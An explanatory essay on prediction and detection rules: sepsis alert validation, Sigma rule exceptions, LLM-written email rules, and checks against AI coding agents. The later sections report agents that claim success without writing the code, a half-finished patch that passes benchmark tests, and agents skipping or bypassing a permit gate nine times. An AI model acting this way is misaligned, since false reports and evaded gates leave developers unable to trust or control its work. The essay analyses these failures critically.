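In 2022 Epic released a new version, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had done so. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. This time the results were close to what Epic had reported, 0.83 to 0.86. The AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the group used only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

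False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of the cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be much too high or too low. The figures also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, when the model gives no reliable score.

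Results still depend on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained version of the model on 198,494 visits in one hospital group. The AUROC was 0.89 with the definition used in training, and 0.94 and 0.85 with two other standard definitions. With the training definition, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before staff ordered a lactate test, which staff often do when they suspect sepsis. This restriction may also have changed which patients were in the comparison, so the drop doesn't prove that the model relied on those orders.

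The way researchers count alerts can matter even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at three hospitals near Boston, without local adjustment. The researchers first gave each stay a single score, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This gave an average AUROC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

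Hospitals often mute alerts for a while after one goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the average fell to 0.53, probably because pauses after early false alerts muted later correct ones. But 0.62 may not be typical, since Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for individual scores with their locally trained version. The hourly method also compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay, so its results don't reflect any benefit from giving higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins.

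Many hospitals haven't switched. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using version 2, and more than 100 still had the original.

### Warnings that change the outcome

Once staff act on a model's alerts, its record becomes harder to interpret. Suppose 100 patients set off an alert for some complication, and 40 of them would have developed it without treatment. If staff treat these patients and prevent half of the cases, only 20 alerts will be recorded as correct. The model's measured precision will be 20% instead of 40% because the treatment worked. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows in simulations that this bias grows as the treatment becomes more effective. A hospital that didn't account for the bias might scrap a useful model.

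With sepsis, the bias can also make an alert look more accurate than it is. The definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used counts a patient only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help a patient meet the definition and so appear correct, while a patient whose sepsis nobody treats never counts as a miss. The group found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, which makes it less likely that alerts added many cases but doesn't show whether they missed untreated patients.

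A hospital could measure the model fairly by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues note that this is hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. They propose estimating how many cases the extra treatment prevented and correcting the figures, which requires data on every factor that affects both who gets treated and how they fare. Dutta's and Tuttle's groups avoided the problem by testing the model before staff could see its scores. That works only until the alerts go live, and patients and treatments keep changing afterwards. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every such model is valid only for a limited time, which usually goes unstated.

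### Exceptions that stay

Security teams also get too many false alarms, and they often respond by adding exceptions to their rules. Suppose the shop's refund rule keeps flagging "I don't want a refund, I want it repaired", so the shop adds an exception for any message containing "repaired". This stops the false alarm, but the rule now misses "You never repaired it, so I want a refund", which it used to catch.

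Sigma is a public collection of rules for spotting attacks in computer logs, and many organisations copy its rules. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, examined 6,859 rule histories from Sigma and a similar collection. People had revised the logic of about 56% of the rules, and over half of the rules had both gained and lost conditions. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined what happens to the exceptions in such rules.

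They examined 8,234 revisions made to Sigma rules over nine years. For each revision, they counted the rule's exceptions, the values listed in those exceptions, and the conditions that make the rule fire. They recorded a new exception if the number of exceptions or values had grown and the number of conditions had not. Counting the values matters because 31% of the new exceptions only added an entry, such as a program's name, to an existing list.

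Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. To test the method, one of them labelled 120 revisions by hand, without a second rater, and found 27 too unclear to label. The rater agreed with 48 of the 58 detected additions that were clear enough to judge. An error rate of that size wouldn't overturn the ratio of additions to withdrawals, which is more than five to one.

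How much an exception weakens a rule depends on how easily an attacker can meet its terms. One Sigma rule looks for programs that read the part of memory where Windows keeps login details. In 2021 a maintainer exempted a normal Windows program by its full path, which is in a protected folder where an attacker would need special privileges to put a file. Other exceptions give only a file name, so the rule ignores any program with that name. A program without special privileges could match 64.1% of the file-path entries in the exceptions.

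The study doesn't show that anyone has exploited these gaps, or that the exceptions were mistakes. If the harmless program is still in use, the exception may still be needed. Dhananjeyan and U suspect that exceptions last because people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exception stops the alerts that would prompt a review. This explanation fits their finding that about three-quarters of removals came within a year, but they didn't test it. Exceptions lasted about as long on rules that were the only one for their type of attack as on other rules. However, only eight of the 71 exceptions on such sole rules were removed, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

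### Rules written by people and by a language model

People write rules after seeing many attacks, while a language model can write one from a single example. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, compared the two at Sublime Security, an email security company. They hid one human-written rule at a time from the company's AI system, ADÉ, gave it one malicious email that the rule would have caught, and had it write a replacement. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails. These are the totals for the 11 pairs of rules they report, counting an email again if more than one rule flagged it:

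| | Human rules | ADÉ's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 3,345 | 740 |
| False alarms | 66 | 16 |
| Average brittleness (0 to 100) | 68.8 | 69.1 |

ADÉ's rules were much narrower overall than the human ones, but about 2% of flags were wrong for both. Two of the 11 pairs of rules account for most of the difference in correct flags. In one, the human rule for a type of business email fraud caught 1,557 emails and ADÉ's caught 35. In the other, for emails impersonating the company Coinbase, ADÉ's rule was broader, with 116 correct flags against 33, but it also raised all 16 of ADÉ's false alarms. ADÉ was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the human authors had seen far more than one email.

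The brittleness score rises when a rule relies on exact matches, such as a particular web domain, and falls when the rule uses things that are harder to change, such as how often the sender has written before. By this measure, the two kinds of rule are about equally brittle. However, the score comes from reading the rules, and nobody tried to get altered emails past them.

The study also doesn't include the share of all malicious emails that either kind missed. Bertiger and colleagues write that security teams very rarely count misses, because they don't know which attacks they failed to notice.

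### A rule against half-finished work

In *I shipped a regex to catch AI agents*, Kawazoe describes a coding agent that wrote a test and reported success without writing the code it was meant to test. To catch such cases, Kawazoe added a rule that used a text pattern to find file names in the task's ticket and stopped the job if the agent hadn't changed all of those files. The rule soon caught a real case.

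But about half the tickets named no files. People wrote things like "The reaction bar feels sluggish on mobile", and the rule had to let all those jobs through.

On the other tickets, the rule raised false alarms. It required changes to files that a ticket mentioned only as background, so Kawazoe made it skip sections with headings such as "References" and "Notes". Colleagues then wrote tickets with sections called "Background" and "Prior Art", which the rule didn't skip. It also misread file names when the system cut off an agent's long output. Kawazoe asked the agents to list their changed files at the end, but they didn't always do so. The rule also stopped agents that had correctly found that the work was already done, because their checking had updated an unrelated file. The patch accepted the agent's own statement that there was nothing to do, although Kawazoe had written the rule to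 avoid relying on such statements.

After six months, Kawazoe deleted the check and about 280 tests written for it. The tests covered only the patterns and headings that Kawazoe already knew about.

A check that already ran later in the process replaced the old rule. Each ticket can include commands that run the software's tests, and the agent gets the output if they fail. Kawazoe calls this strictly better than the old rule. That is true only if the tests cover whatever the agent left out, and Trae's half-finished Django patch passed SWE-bench's tests. Kawazoe doesn't report how many unfinished jobs either check caught.

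### A gate that checked the paperwork

*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a gate for changes to Zabriskie, an app for chatting about concerts as they happen. Every change needed a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence such as passing tests. AI agents skipped, broke or bypassed the permit nine times.

Meiklejohn responded each time with another patch, and Claude wrote most of them. Some patches only added reminders to the agents' instructions, and one was a script that agents could choose to install. Another added a check that refused any upload that came with a rewritten evidence file. Every upload rewrote that file, so the check locked everyone out.

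Then a change with a valid permit and passing tests turned every page of the app blank during a concert. The change added an animation for liking comments, and some misplaced code made pages crash once they had loaded. The tests had covered only the loading screen. Meiklejohn had to restore the old version directly on the hosting service, because reversing the change normally would have meant waiting for the gate.

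Meiklejohn had the faulty code moved instead of patching the permits again, and added a browser test that fails if a page throws an unhandled error.

Both developers were writing about something that had gone wrong, so their accounts can't tell us how often such rules fail.

### When a narrow rule is worth keeping

Meiklejohn's browser test is also a narrow rule. It would pass a page that loads properly but shows the wrong concert. The test is still worth having because the crash it checks for has happened once and could easily happen again, and the test takes little effort to run. It does harm only if someone takes a pass to mean that the app works.

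A narrow rule can also catch what broader ones miss. One of Sublime's human-written rules looks for explicit spam sent as Google Group invitations. It flagged only ten emails, all correctly, and none of the company's other rules had caught them.

The consequences of a false alarm also matter. Sublime's rules usually send an email to a person or another model for review, so a false alarm wastes a little time. Kawazoe's rule stopped the whole job, but it might have been worth keeping if it had only printed a warning, since it was fast and had caught at least one real fault.

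Written rules are also useful because people can read them and see what they leave out. Dhananjeyan and U could sort Sigma's exceptions by their text alone. They suggest starting a review with the 12.3% of file-path entries that are broad and easy for an attacker to meet, and leaving alone the 18.4% that name one specific file in a protected place. They also suggest giving each exception a review date. In one case, a maintainer had already replaced exceptions for bare names such as `chrome.exe` with full file paths.

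Stating a rule's limits doesn't help if nobody acts on them. In 2022 a Sigma maintainer exempted everything in the "Program Files" folder from a rule that can reveal ransomware, and added a comment telling users to narrow the exemption to the specific programs they run. Three and a half years later the exemption was unchanged, and everyone who copies the rule gets it.

The shop could keep its refund rule on similar terms. Most of the messages the rule flagged in the inbox sample were refund requests, so the separate queue saves some work. Staff would still have to read the rest, because the rule misses more than half of the requests. If the shop gets too much mail for that, it can read a random sample of the unflagged messages each month and estimate how many requests the rule is missing. A security team would find this much harder, because attacks are so rare that the team might read many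 thousands of log records without finding an attack that its rules had missed.
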